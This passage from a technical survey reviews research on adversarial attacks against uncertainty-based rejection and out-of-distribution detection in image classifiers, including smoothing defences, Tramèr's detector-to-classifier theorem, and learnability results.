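The dropout attack had to push a score below a fixed threshold. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, set a stricter condition:

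$$\min_{\delta}\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{confidence}(x+\delta)>0.95,\;\; \text{uncertainty}(x+\delta)\le \text{uncertainty}(x)$$

In this attack, the model's confidence is in the wrong category. The altered input's uncertainty score must be no higher than the original's, so any threshold that rejects the altered input also rejects the original.

The uncertainty of a Bayesian neural network changes too abruptly for this search to work easily, so they attacked a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty changes more smoothly. The tasks were to detect spam and to tell apart the members of two pairs of digits and two pairs of clothing items. The attack succeeded on every input, although the model's confidence often stopped at about 0.948, just short of the goal.

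The attacker could keep the uncertainty low with almost no extra change to the images. For the digits 3 and 8, the average change per pixel was 0.029 when the attacker aimed only for confidence and 0.030 when the attacker also limited uncertainty. For the digits 1 and 9, it was 0.053 in both cases.

Grosse and colleagues then tested the altered inputs on a Bayesian neural network that had not been used in the attack. It misclassified many of them, often with high confidence and low uncertainty. By contrast, it was generally more uncertain about the Carlini-Wagner examples it misclassified, which had been made on an ordinary network. Lowering uncertainty on one kind of Bayesian model can therefore lower it on another. The experiment compared distributions of scores without setting a threshold, so it gives no rejection rates.

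### Four Bayesian methods on both tasks

Feng and colleagues, who found the errors in Smith and Gal's cats-and-dogs code, also trained their own Bayesian networks and attacked them with adversarial examples and perturbed OOD inputs. They trained the networks with four methods: Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (on a network of about 100,000 weights), Monte Carlo dropout, and two kinds of variational inference. One kind fits a distribution over the weights, and the other fits a distribution over the functions the network computes. The function-space version was the state of the art among approximate methods.

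The networks classified MNIST digits, FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) or CIFAR-10 photographs, and the attacker's ℓ∞ budgets were 0.3, 0.1 and 8/255, respectively. At each step the attacker drew ten networks from the fitted distribution and followed the gradient of their averaged prediction. The defender averaged the predictions of 100 networks. The rejection score was always predictive entropy, because Feng and colleagues had found no advantage in using disagreement.

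For adversarial examples, they compared a non-adaptive and an adaptive attack. The non-adaptive attack, ordinary PGD, ran 40 steps aimed at causing an error and ignored the uncertainty score. The adaptive attack, PGD+, ran the same 40 steps and then another 40 to lower the entropy, staying within the allowed distance from the original image. PGD+ was stronger than both an 80-step attack on accuracy alone and an 80-step attack on a weighted sum of accuracy and uncertainty.

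Without a rejection rule, the dropout network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.1% to 4.2% under PGD, and an ordinary network's fell from 93.5% to 4.7%.

Feng and colleagues tested rejection on sets in which half of the images were ordinary and half were the kind that should be rejected. They rejected the most uncertain 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 99% of the images, and averaged the accuracy on the accepted images over all these rates to get the average selective accuracy. If the classifier gets all ordinary images right and all others wrong, accuracy starts at 50%. With a perfect uncertainty score, the images that should be rejected are removed first, so accuracy reaches 100% once half of all images are rejected. With the worst possible score, the ordinary images are removed first, and accuracy falls to zero. Random rejection keeps accuracy at 50%.

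Feng and colleagues give the ceiling as 87.5 and the floor as 12.5, which would be right if accuracy changed in a straight line. The actual path is curved because the number of accepted images shrinks. After a perfect score has rejected a share r of all images, accuracy is 0.5/(1 − r) until r reaches one half, so the average is

$$\int_0^{0.5}\frac{0.5}{1-r}\,dr + 0.5 = \tfrac12\ln 2+\tfrac12 \approx 0.847$$

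The exact ceiling is therefore about 84.7, and the floor, calculated the same way, is about 15.3. The table gives each method's average selective accuracy.

| Data and method | Adversarial, PGD | Adversarial, PGD+ | OOD, unaltered | OOD, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 63.2 | 60.2 | 83.9 | 47.2 |
| MNIST, dropout | 24.6 | 27.3 | 83.9 | 20.0 |
| MNIST, variational (weights) | 35.3 | 20.3 | 83.9 | 18.0 |
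| MNIST, variational (functions) | 38.8 | 17.5 | 84.1 | 15.5 |
| FashionMNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 47.7 | 41.3 | 77.6 | 45.1 |
| FashionMNIST, dropout | 31.9 | 28.9 | 77.1 | 21.4 |
| FashionMNIST, variational (weights) | 30.7 | 24.9 | 75.3 | 16.8 |
| FashionMNIST, variational (functions) | 30.9 | 24.2 | 76.8 | 15.2 |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 22.9 | 19.7 | 77.5 | 15.3 |
| CIFAR-10, variational (weights) | 19.8 | 19.9 | 79.2 | 15.3 |
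| CIFAR-10, variational (functions) | 20.8 | 20.1 | 80.5 | 15.2 |

The OOD inputs were clothing for the MNIST networks, digits for the FashionMNIST networks and house numbers for the CIFAR-10 networks. In the last column, 40 steps of PGD altered only the OOD images, lowering the networks' entropy on them.

The rejection rule mostly failed against adversarial examples even when the attacker ignored it. Ordinary PGD lowered the dropout network's score on CIFAR-10 to 22.9, far below the 50 of random rejection, because it made the network more certain about altered photographs than about clean ones. The adaptive stage lowered the score only slightly more, to 19.7. It had a larger effect on the variational networks on MNIST, lowering the function-space version's score from 38.8 to 17.5.

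The same rule worked well on unaltered OOD inputs, where every method scored at least 75. After PGD perturbed the house numbers, the dropout network's score fell from 77.5 to 15.3. This is the lowest possible score, so the rule must have rejected almost every ordinary photograph before it rejected any altered house number.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did noticeably better. On MNIST it scored 63.2 under PGD and 60.2 under PGD+, so its uncertainty still carried some information about which images an attacker had altered, even though the network classified fewer than 1% of them correctly. On FashionMNIST it scored slightly below random, and on both datasets it fell below random when OOD inputs were perturbed. The result gives limited support to Smith and Gal's view that better approximations would help. Nobody knows whether the advantage would last in larger networks, where the method requires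 too much computation to run, or against an attack tuned for it.

Feng and colleagues did not test deep ensembles, which Jung and Lau used to get their results. An attacker can apply PGD+ to an ensemble without changing the method, since the averaged prediction and its entropy both have gradients. Lowering the entropy also limits the disagreement score. These are reasons to expect a similar failure, but they don't show how large it would be.

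### Natural and optimised inputs

The results for perturbed house numbers complicate the comparison between OOD inputs and adversarial examples. The dropout network's score was 77.5 for unaltered house numbers, 78.2 after adding random noise with a standard deviation equal to the attacker's budget, and 75.3 after a single FGSM step. The 40-step search lowered it to 15.3. Rejection failed because the attacker searched for a change that lowered the score, not because of how much the images changed.

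Networks without Bayesian methods have the same weakness. In *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues cite their earlier finding that even a small attack budget can make an undefended network less uncertain about OOD inputs than about any ordinary input.

Detection may therefore depend on whether an input is natural or has been optimised against the model. The figures of 22.9 for attacked photographs and 77.5 for house numbers compare an optimised input with a natural one. When both are optimised, the figures are 19.7 and 15.3, and the OOD inputs are no longer easier to detect.

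An attack that only aims to make the classifier mislabel a dog tends to lower the uncertainty as a side effect, so the attacker doesn't need to know about the rejection rule, but an attacker who wants a house number accepted has to work against the rule from the start. This is still easier than the adaptive attack on a dog, because the classifier can assign the house number to any of the ten categories and the attacker doesn't have to turn a confident right answer into a confident wrong one.

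How much this matters depends on where a system's inputs come from. Uncertainty-based rejection may work well when a wildlife camera photographs an unknown species, which is a natural OOD input. But a malware writer can keep altering a program until a detector accepts it.

### Raising uncertainty to force rejection

An attacker can also push uncertainty up. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, developed a method that can move a Bayesian model's prediction towards any distribution the attacker chooses. In one version, the attacker picks a target distribution π_A and solves

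$$\min_{x'}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_A(y)\,\Vert\,\pi(y\mid x',D)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x'-x\rVert_2\le\varepsilon$$

where D is the training data and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's prediction is from the target. To raise the entropy, the target gives every category the same probability. To lower it, the target gives one category all the probability. The method needs only sampled predictions, so it applies even where nobody can compute the Bayesian distribution exactly.

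The attack targeted a small network trained on MNIST, with two hidden layers of ten units each. The OOD inputs were images of the letters A to J from notMNIST. Before the attack, the digits had low entropy and the letters mostly had high entropy. The attack almost removed this difference by raising the entropy of the digits and lowering that of the letters, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels, this budget changes each pixel by about 0.018. On a balanced mixture of digits and letters, accuracy on the accepted images fell sharply at every threshold.

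Raising the entropy for digits was easier than lowering it for letters. A likely reason is that entropy is high near the boundary between categories, so an attacker trying to raise it only has to move the image close to that boundary. Arce and colleagues also ran the attack on a deep ensemble, and the attack needed little adaptation.

Their experiments with linear regression show that uncertainty isn't equally easy to move in every model. For a Bayesian linear regression with known noise σ², the variance of the prediction is

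$$x'^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}x' + \sigma^2$$

where the matrix Λ grows with the training data. The first term rises as the input moves away from the data. In a test with two input variables and ten training points, an attacker tried to quadruple the variance for one input. A change as large as the variables' own standard deviation was still not enough, because the input had to leave the region of the training data. This is the behaviour that early researchers hoped for from Bayesian neural networks. In the network trained on digits, small changes to each pixel were enough to move the uncertainty a long way.

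Forced rejection harms the people behind the system. Ledda and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses a model's uncertainty to decide whether a patient's data are sufficient for a diagnosis. An attacker who raises the uncertainty can overload the hospital with unnecessary further tests. To do this, the attacker minimises

$$-\frac{1}{c}\sum_{k=1}^{c}\log f_k(x+\delta)$$

where c is the number of categories and f_k the probability of category k. The sum is smallest when all the probabilities are equal, which is also where entropy is highest. The attacker needs neither the true label nor any medical knowledge.

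Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 scans a day and its rejection rule sends the most uncertain 5%, or 50, to a doctor. If an attacker alters 200 scans so that the rule rejects them all, the doctor receives about 240, made up of those 200 and about 40 of the others. The hospital could raise the threshold to shorten the queue, but it would then accept more of the scans that really are unusual.

Ledda and colleagues tested attacks that lower uncertainty and attacks that raise it on an ordinary network that assigns each pixel of a photograph to one of 21 categories. They measured uncertainty as the entropy averaged over all pixels, and used an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Attacks that lowered the entropy brought it to zero, and attacks that raised it pushed almost every photograph above 2.5 nats, out of a maximum of 3.04. The attacker could therefore choose almost any score from zero to the maximum. The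 range was much narrower for an adversarially trained network.

Ledda and colleagues describe an attack by Galil and El-Yaniv that raises the uncertainty of correct predictions and lowers that of wrong ones, without changing any predicted label. Accuracy stays the same, so a user who monitors only accuracy sees nothing unusual, but the rejection rule now rejects correct predictions and accepts wrong ones. The attacker needs the true labels to do this. Another variant, by Obadinma and colleagues, gives each input a random level of confidence. It does less damage but leaves a more natural-looking spread of scores.

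### A defence by smoothing

Some researchers have tried to make the score itself harder to move. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, proposed ROSS, which works on an already trained classifier. It makes 25 copies of the input, adds different random noise to each and computes an existing OOD score for every copy. In their convention, a high score marks an ordinary input. ROSS takes the median of the 25 scores, S_med, and their typical distance from the median, σ_med. The final score is

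$$\min(S_{95},S_{\text{med}}) + \max(0,\,S_{\text{med}}-S_{95})\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\sigma_{\text{med}}}\right)$$

where S₉₅ is the value that 95% of held-out ordinary images exceed, and λ is 0.05.

The idea is that noise changes the scores of OOD inputs more than those of ordinary inputs. Inputs with a median score above S₉₅ therefore get a bonus, which is larger if their scores are stable. Inputs with lower medians get no bonus because some far-OOD inputs have low but very stable scores, and a bonus would make them look ordinary. Using the median also limits the influence of a few extreme scores.

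Stoica and colleagues tested two attacks, each using 40 steps of PGD. PGD-max raises the score of OOD inputs so that the system accepts them. PGD-min lowers the score of ordinary inputs so that the system rejects them. The table gives AUROCs for a CIFAR-10 classifier, averaged over six OOD datasets.

| Score | PGD-max, 2/255 | PGD-max, 4/255 | PGD-max, 8/255 | PGD-min, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
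| Top softmax probability | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| The same with ROSS | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Generalized entropy | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| The same with ROSS | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Distance to decision boundaries | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| The same with ROSS | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Without smoothing, all three scores ranked most perturbed OOD inputs as more ordinary than real CIFAR-10 images at the largest budget. ROSS prevented this reversal and remained useful for detection at the smaller budgets, but at 8/255 its best AUROC was 0.59, only slightly better than guessing. With a CIFAR-100 classifier and the same budget, its AUROC was between 0.38 and 0.45, so it still tended to rank attacked OOD inputs as more ordinary than in-distribution images.

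ROSS performs about equally well against both attacks, unlike earlier methods. PRO, for example, searches for small changes that lower an input's score and uses the lower value. Combined with generalized entropy at 8/255, it reached 0.56 against PGD-min but only 0.11 against PGD-max. A defender who tests against only one of these attacks could miss such a weakness.

The protection reduces performance on unaltered inputs. The next table shows how the AUROC of ROSS with generalized entropy depends on the amount of noise.

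| Standard deviation of noise | No attack | PGD-max, 4/255 | PGD-max, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

Stoica and colleagues chose a noise level of 0.1. More noise hides the attacker's perturbation, but it also hides the details that distinguish ordinary images from OOD ones. No noise level in the table gives good detection both without an attack and under an attack at 8/255.

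The main attacks followed the gradient of the original score, ignoring the noise and the bonus for stability. Stoica and colleagues argue that this is the harder test, because at their noise level the original gradient gives the attacker a more precise direction than an average over noisy copies. They also ran an adaptive attack that targeted ROSS directly using such an average. With five copies and a budget of 4/255, the AUROC was about 3 points higher under this attack than under the standard one. Attacks without access to the model could not reliably lower ROSS's performance within the usual budgets.

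A single adaptive attack is limited evidence. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on dropout also left most of the images detectable, but they then found an objective that worked better. Neither PGD-min nor PGD-max has to produce a wrong label, so the tests also don't show how often ROSS would reject an image of a dog that an attacker had altered to be classified as a cat.

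## Is detecting adversarial examples harder in principle?

Attackers have broken many detectors, but that does not show that every possible detector would fail. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that one can turn a detector that withstands all perturbations up to size ε into a classifier that never rejects and withstands all perturbations up to size ε/2. The classifier may take impractically long to run. Robust classifiers have been very hard to build, so equally robust detectors are probably hard to build too.

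### From a detector to a classifier

In this setting a detector f outputs either a category or ⊥, which stands for rejection. It fails on an ordinary image x with label y if it misclassifies or rejects x itself, or if it gives a wrong category to any altered image x̂ within distance ε. Its robust risk is the share of ordinary images on which it fails:

$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{det}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat x)\le\varepsilon}\mathbf 1\{f(x)\neq y\ \text{ or }\ f(\hat x)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}\Big]$$

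The indicator **1** equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, so a single bad x̂ is enough for a failure. For a classifier g that always answers, the robust risk is

$$R^{\varepsilon}(g)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat x)\le\varepsilon}\mathbf 1\{g(\hat x)\neq y\}\Big]$$

The theorem states that a detector with robust risk β at distance ε yields a classifier with robust risk at most β at distance ε/2. Given an input x̂, the classifier works as follows:

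1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts, output its category.
2. If it rejects, search the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and output the category of that input.
3. If there is no such input, output a random category.

Suppose each input is a single number, with every unaltered cat at 0 and every unaltered dog at 10. A detector outputs "cat" for inputs of 2 or less and "dog" for inputs of 8 or more, and rejects everything in between. If an attacker moves a cat by up to 7, the detector either still outputs "cat" or rejects the input. The same holds for dogs, so the detector is robust at ε = 7, and the new classifier should be robust at 3.5.

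If the attacker moves a cat to 3.5, the detector rejects it and the search covers 0 to 7. In that range, the detector accepts only inputs from 0 to 2, so the classifier correctly outputs "cat". At 5, the search would cover 1.5 to 8.5 and could find either category, but an attacker with a budget of 3.5 can't move a cat that far.

To prove the theorem, suppose the classifier gives a wrong answer for some x̂ within ε/2 of an ordinary image x. This can happen in three ways:

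- The detector accepted x̂ and gave it a wrong category. Since x̂ is within ε of x, the detector fails on x.
- The detector rejected x̂, and the search found an accepted input x′ with a wrong category. The distance from x to x̂ is at most ε/2, and so is the distance from x̂ to x′. By the triangle inequality, x′ is within ε of x, so the detector fails on x.
- The detector rejected everything within ε/2 of x̂. That includes x itself, so the detector rejects an unaltered image, which is also a failure.

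The classifier therefore fails only on images where the detector fails too.

Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. The receiver can detect one or two flipped bits, because turning one codeword into the other takes three flips. It can correct only one, by choosing the nearest codeword. An unaltered image corresponds to a codeword, a perturbation to the flipped bits, and the classifier's search to finding the nearest codeword.

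Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be converted into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects any input that has a differently classified input within ε/2. In the example, a classifier with its boundary at 5 becomes a detector that rejects inputs between 1.5 and 8.5. The conversion reduces accuracy on unaltered images because the detector also rejects those close to the boundary.

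If running time doesn't matter, the option to reject therefore at most doubles the perturbation budget a defence can withstand. Defences with mathematically guaranteed accuracy fit this pattern. Tramèr cites a CIFAR-10 classifier with a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at a budget of 4/255, and a detector with 37% at 8/255.

### What published detectors would imply

The classifier is slow because it has to search for an accepted input. For a CIFAR image, the search covers a region with 3,072 dimensions, and no known efficient method is certain to find one there. Tramèr argues that a very robust classifier would be surprising even with unlimited computing, because nobody knows how to turn extra computing into robustness and the main obstacle seems to be a shortage of training data. Adversarially trained networks can reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images but do much worse on new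 ones. Converting a detector into a classifier needs no extra training data.

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors, including those of Feinman and colleagues and of Lee and colleagues. For most, he estimated a lower bound on accuracy by subtracting three error rates from 100%: the error rate on ordinary images, the false rejection rate and the share of attacks missed. For a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues, these were 5%, 20% and 19%, which leaves 56%. He then compared each result with the accuracy of the best robust classifier he knew of at half the budget. The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results, including those for detectors by Miller and colleagues and by Roth and colleagues.

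| Detector | Budget ε | Accuracy implied by reported results | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | ℓ2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | ℓ2, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | ℓ2, 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Lee and colleagues | ℓ∞, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Roth and colleagues | ℓ∞, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the reported results implied a slow classifier more robust than any then known, often by a wide margin. Roth and colleagues' detector was one of the two exceptions. On MNIST, Raghuram and colleagues reported success against an attacker who could change an image by more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another category, which is enough to turn one digit into another.

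Most of the 14 detectors had not been tested against adaptive attacks, and Tramèr treated their results against fixed attacks as estimates of the worst case. Lee and colleagues' detection rates may therefore be accurate for the attacks they tried, but the theorem makes it implausible that the same rates would hold against every attack within the perturbation budget.

The theorem doesn't rule out a detector that catches non-adaptive attacks well but may miss other altered images within the same distance. It also applies only when the distance obeys the triangle inequality, and the usual measure of size for adversarial patches (conspicuous stickers added to a scene) does not. Finally, the theorem covers only classification. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites a proof by Gluch and Goldwasser that, for some tasks with many valid answers, detecting adversarial inputs is strictly harder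 than correcting the output with extra computation.

The theorem also doesn't cover OOD inputs, because its construction recovers the correct category, and an OOD input such as a house number has none. The theorem shows that detecting adversarial examples is about as hard as classifying them, but not that detecting them is harder than detecting OOD inputs. That comparison needs a separate theory of OOD detection.

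### When can a system learn to detect OOD inputs?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when training on ordinary data alone can produce a reliable OOD detector. They extended the work in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). If a share α of inputs is OOD, the overall risk of a rule h is

$$R^{\alpha}(h)=(1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha\,R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

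where the two terms on the right contain its average loss on ordinary and on OOD inputs. Detection is learnable for a given set of possible situations if one algorithm approaches the lowest achievable risk in each of them as the training data grow.

OOD detection is not learnable if the detector has to work in every possible situation. Suppose a fifth of ordinary inputs and a fifth of OOD inputs come from the same pool of images, so no detector can tell them apart. Accepting the pool causes errors on 20% of OOD inputs, while rejecting it causes errors on 20% of ordinary ones. If 10% of all inputs are OOD, accepting the pool gives an overall error rate of 2% and rejecting it gives 18%. If 90% are OOD, the two figures swap. The training data contain no OOD inputs, so a detector can't learn from them which choice is better.

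Fang and colleagues proved that, for detectors built from standard fully connected networks, OOD detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite, even when the training and OOD data don't overlap. Digital images meet this condition, but there are 256³⁰⁷² possible CIFAR images, so the result offers little practical reassurance. They also found more favourable cases, including OOD images that differ clearly from the training images in both content and style. They concluded that no single OOD detector should be expected to work in every setting.

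Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition of learnability by letting the amount of training data needed depend on the situation. Even under this definition, detection isn't always learnable when ordinary and OOD inputs don't overlap, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. It becomes learnable if a gap wider than a known distance τ separates the two. Their general procedure then amounts to accepting any input within τ of a training input. This rule never accepts an OOD input, and with enough training data it accepts nearly all ordinary ones.

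The same rule can fail completely on adversarial examples. If a photograph of a dog is well within τ of a training image, a small perturbation leaves it within τ, so the rule accepts it even if the classifier now outputs "cat". But if a house number is more than τ + ε from every training image, a perturbation of size ε can't bring it within τ, so the rule still rejects it. A guarantee based on distance can therefore cover OOD inputs, even perturbed ones, without covering adversarial examples. Many practical detectors instead measure distance between a network's hidden values, and a small change to the pixels can change those values a lot.

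### Average and worst cases

Tests of OOD detection usually measure an average over a source of inputs Q, while robustness to attack depends on the worst point near each image:

$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}[\text{accept } x]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\mathbf 1\{\text{accept } x+\delta \text{ with a wrong label}\}\Big]$$

Suppose that, around every ordinary image, one altered version in a million receives both a wrong label and a low uncertainty score. Random changes would cause an accepted error about once in a million tries, but an attacker who can always find such a version would succeed on every image. Feng and colleagues found a similar contrast between random noise and deliberate search on images of house numbers.

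Averaging makes the task easier only if nobody chooses the source to defeat the rule. A source that produces only one input, which the rule wrongly accepts, has an average error rate of 100%. A guarantee for every possible source is therefore also a worst-case guarantee, which helps explain why the general results on OOD detection are so negative. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors do better than this theory predicts because benchmark data have favourable properties and the samples are average-case.

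### Guarantees for arbitrary inputs

The best theoretical support for a single ability comes from Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*. They proved that a system that may reject can limit its errors on any test inputs, natural or adversarial, with no perturbation budget. The setting has three steps:

1. The system trains a classifier h on n labelled inputs from an ordinary source.
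2. An attacker who knows h and the algorithm takes n fresh ordinary inputs and replaces any number of them with anything at all.
3. The system receives the resulting batch without labels and decides which inputs to reject.

The theory covers tasks with two categories and assumes that the true labelling rule belongs to a known class of classifiers. The size of the class enters through its VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that its members can split into two groups in every possible way. With probability at least 1 − δ, the system accepts and misclassifies at most a share ε\* of the batch, and its rule rejects at most a share ε\* of the original ordinary inputs, where

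$$\varepsilon^{*}=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n}+\frac1n\log_2\frac1\delta$$

For d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, ε\* is about 5.9%. With 50,000 training inputs, as in CIFAR-10, the bound exceeds 100% once d passes about 1,500, so it is of little use for large neural networks.

The algorithm, called Rejectron, searches the class for a classifier that agrees with h on all the training data but disagrees with it on more than ε\* of the batch. It then rejects every input on which the two disagree and repeats the search among the remaining inputs, stopping when it finds no such classifier. At that point, h is wrong on at most ε\* of the batch among accepted inputs. Otherwise the true labelling rule, which also agrees with h on the training data, would be such a classifier. The algorithm rejects few ordinary inputs, because it never rejects a training input and the fresh ordinary inputs come from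 the same source.

Rejectron resembles the disagreement score because both compare classifiers that fit the same training data. But the members of an ensemble may all make the same mistake, while Rejectron searches a whole class of classifiers for one that doesn't make it.

The system needs the unlabelled batch as well as the option to reject. Suppose the task is to learn an interval on a line, where inputs inside the interval are positive. The training inputs are at 1, 2, 3, ..., 100, and all are negative. The true interval might be 40.2 to 40.8, between two training inputs. Without the batch, the system can reject every gap, and with it almost all future ordinary inputs, or it can accept the gaps and be wrong whenever an attacker submits 40.5. If the batch contains 1,000 inputs between 40 and 41, the system can reject that gap alone.

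This doesn't contradict Tramèr's theorem, which concerns a detector fixed before the attack that judges each input separately. Rejectron chooses what to reject after the whole batch arrives, and its guarantee also applies to the batch as a whole. With ε\* at 5.9%, the guarantee allows up to 5,900 accepted errors among 100,000 inputs, so it offers little protection against a malware author who needs only one file to get through.

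Nor is there a fixed limit on how much of the batch the system rejects. In the version of the theory where the test inputs come from a source Q and the training inputs from P,

$$\text{rejection rate on } Q\;\le\;\text{rejection rate on } P+\lVert P-Q\rVert_{\text{TV}}$$

The last term, the total variation distance, is 0 when the sources are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all, in which case the system may reject everything. Rejecting everything would be harmless for house numbers, which lie outside this theory, but a problem for a hospital that buys a new scanner. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn that groups of people who are rare in the training data could face more rejections.

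To keep errors and rejections near ε, the guarantee requires on the order of d/ε² training inputs and as many test inputs, whereas ordinary learning, in which training and test inputs come from the same source, requires about d/ε training inputs. If the best classifier in the class has an error rate of η, no algorithm can guarantee that errors and rejections both stay below √(η/8), which is 3.5% for η = 1%.

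Goldwasser and colleagues also compared natural and adversarial inputs in an experiment with handwritten letters. They trained on eight lower-case letters. The natural test set added the upper-case forms of those letters, while the adversarial test set added thousands of near-copies of a few letters that another classifier had misclassified. SelectiveNet, a network trained to reject uncertain inputs, gave these results:

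| Test set | Rejected | Errors among accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letters | 21.08% | 0.02% |
| Natural shift | 45.89% | 0.81% |
| Adversarial | 24.04% | 76.78% |

SelectiveNet rejected the adversarial set only slightly more often than ordinary letters. Half of that set was ordinary letters, which would have kept its overall error rate below about 50%, so the 76.78% error rate probably covers only the adversarial half. A simplified version of Rejectron, which trains a classifier to tell the batch from the training data, kept both errors and false rejections low on both sets. But the near-copies made the attack unusually easy to spot. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports that the method performed poorly with deep networks under a stronger attack.

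### Later extensions

Palumbo and colleagues applied Tramèr's construction to a system that receives the unlabelled test inputs and faces perturbations of limited size. *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (2021) had studied the same setting without rejection. If some classifier withstands perturbations of size 2, the earlier guarantee covers attacks of size 1, and adding rejection extends it to attacks of size 3. However, the algorithm may fail to find a classifier that meets its conditions, and then there is no guarantee.

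Running time is a more basic obstacle, because each of Rejectron's searches must find the classifier with the fewest errors on a set of labelled inputs, which is intractable even for some very simple classes of classifiers. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) considers an apparently easier task, in which the system may reject a whole test set but not individual inputs. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proved that the two tasks are equally hard, up to a reasonable increase in running time, if nothing is assumed about the training data.

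Both are therefore hard even for halfspaces, the classifiers that divide inputs with a flat boundary. An efficient algorithm for either task would also solve a learning problem for which decades of work have produced no efficient algorithm. However, *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives efficient algorithms for halfspaces and other simple classes when the training data follow a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian. Klivans and colleagues showed that halfspaces also become tractable if the system can request labels for inputs of its choice before the test.

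Limited computing power can also make unfamiliar inputs undetectable. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) consider a defender who publishes a classifier and a rule for flagging inputs, and an attacker who may submit any input. They prove that every learnable classification task has either a defence that works against all much weaker attackers or an attack that works against all much weaker defenders. "Much weaker" means having roughly the square root of the other side's computing resources.

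One of their tasks uses public-key encryption. Each ordinary input contains a public key, a bit and an encrypted copy of that bit. The correct label is the value of the encrypted bit, but a classifier can read the unencrypted one instead. An attacker pairs a random bit with the encryption of another random bit. The two bits differ in half of these inputs, which never happens in ordinary data, and the classifier mislabels that half. If the encryption is secure, no efficient defender can tell the attacker's inputs from ordinary ones. Rejectron could in theory find a classifier that exposes the mismatch, but it would have to break the encryption to do so.

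## Does improving one ability improve the other?

The theorems treat rejecting OOD inputs and withstanding attacks separately, so they don't show whether the same property of a network makes it good at both. Experiments can address this by changing how a network is trained and measuring both abilities. If the two were one ability, anything that improved one should improve the other.

A common cause, such as a better network design, can improve detection of both adversarial examples and out-of-distribution inputs, so a correlation between the two across models is only weak evidence that they are a single ability. A change in training that improves one and harms the other is stronger evidence that they are separate. The most useful experiments therefore change one thing and keep the network design and training data fixed.

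Withstanding an attack can also mean either that the network still classifies an altered picture of a dog as a dog or that the system rejects the picture. Adversarial training aims at correct classification, whereas Jung and Lau improved rejection by adding attack-trained members to their committee.

### Adversarial training and unaltered OOD inputs

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) provides the most controlled evidence. It compares 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different training methods. It tests each network with 21 OOD detectors on eight OOD sets, which range from photographs of similar objects to handwritten digits. Fifteen of the networks used PGD-based adversarial training with different budgets, including zero, which amounts to ordinary training.

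The table shows nine of the fifteen. The calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. The AUROC is an average over all detectors and OOD sets.

| Training budget | Accuracy on ordinary images | Calibration error | AUROC for OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9% | 3.5% | 0.89 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 73.2% | 1.6% | 0.88 |
| ℓ2, 1 | 70.5% | 3.4% | 0.86 |
| ℓ2, 3 | 62.9% | 9.1% | 0.80 |
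| ℓ2, 5 | 56.2% | 12.7% | 0.74 |
| ℓ∞, 0.5/255 | 73.8% | 1.2% | 0.87 |
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | 69.1% | 4.8% | 0.83 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 63.9% | 8.9% | 0.80 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 54.6% | 13.3% | 0.71 |

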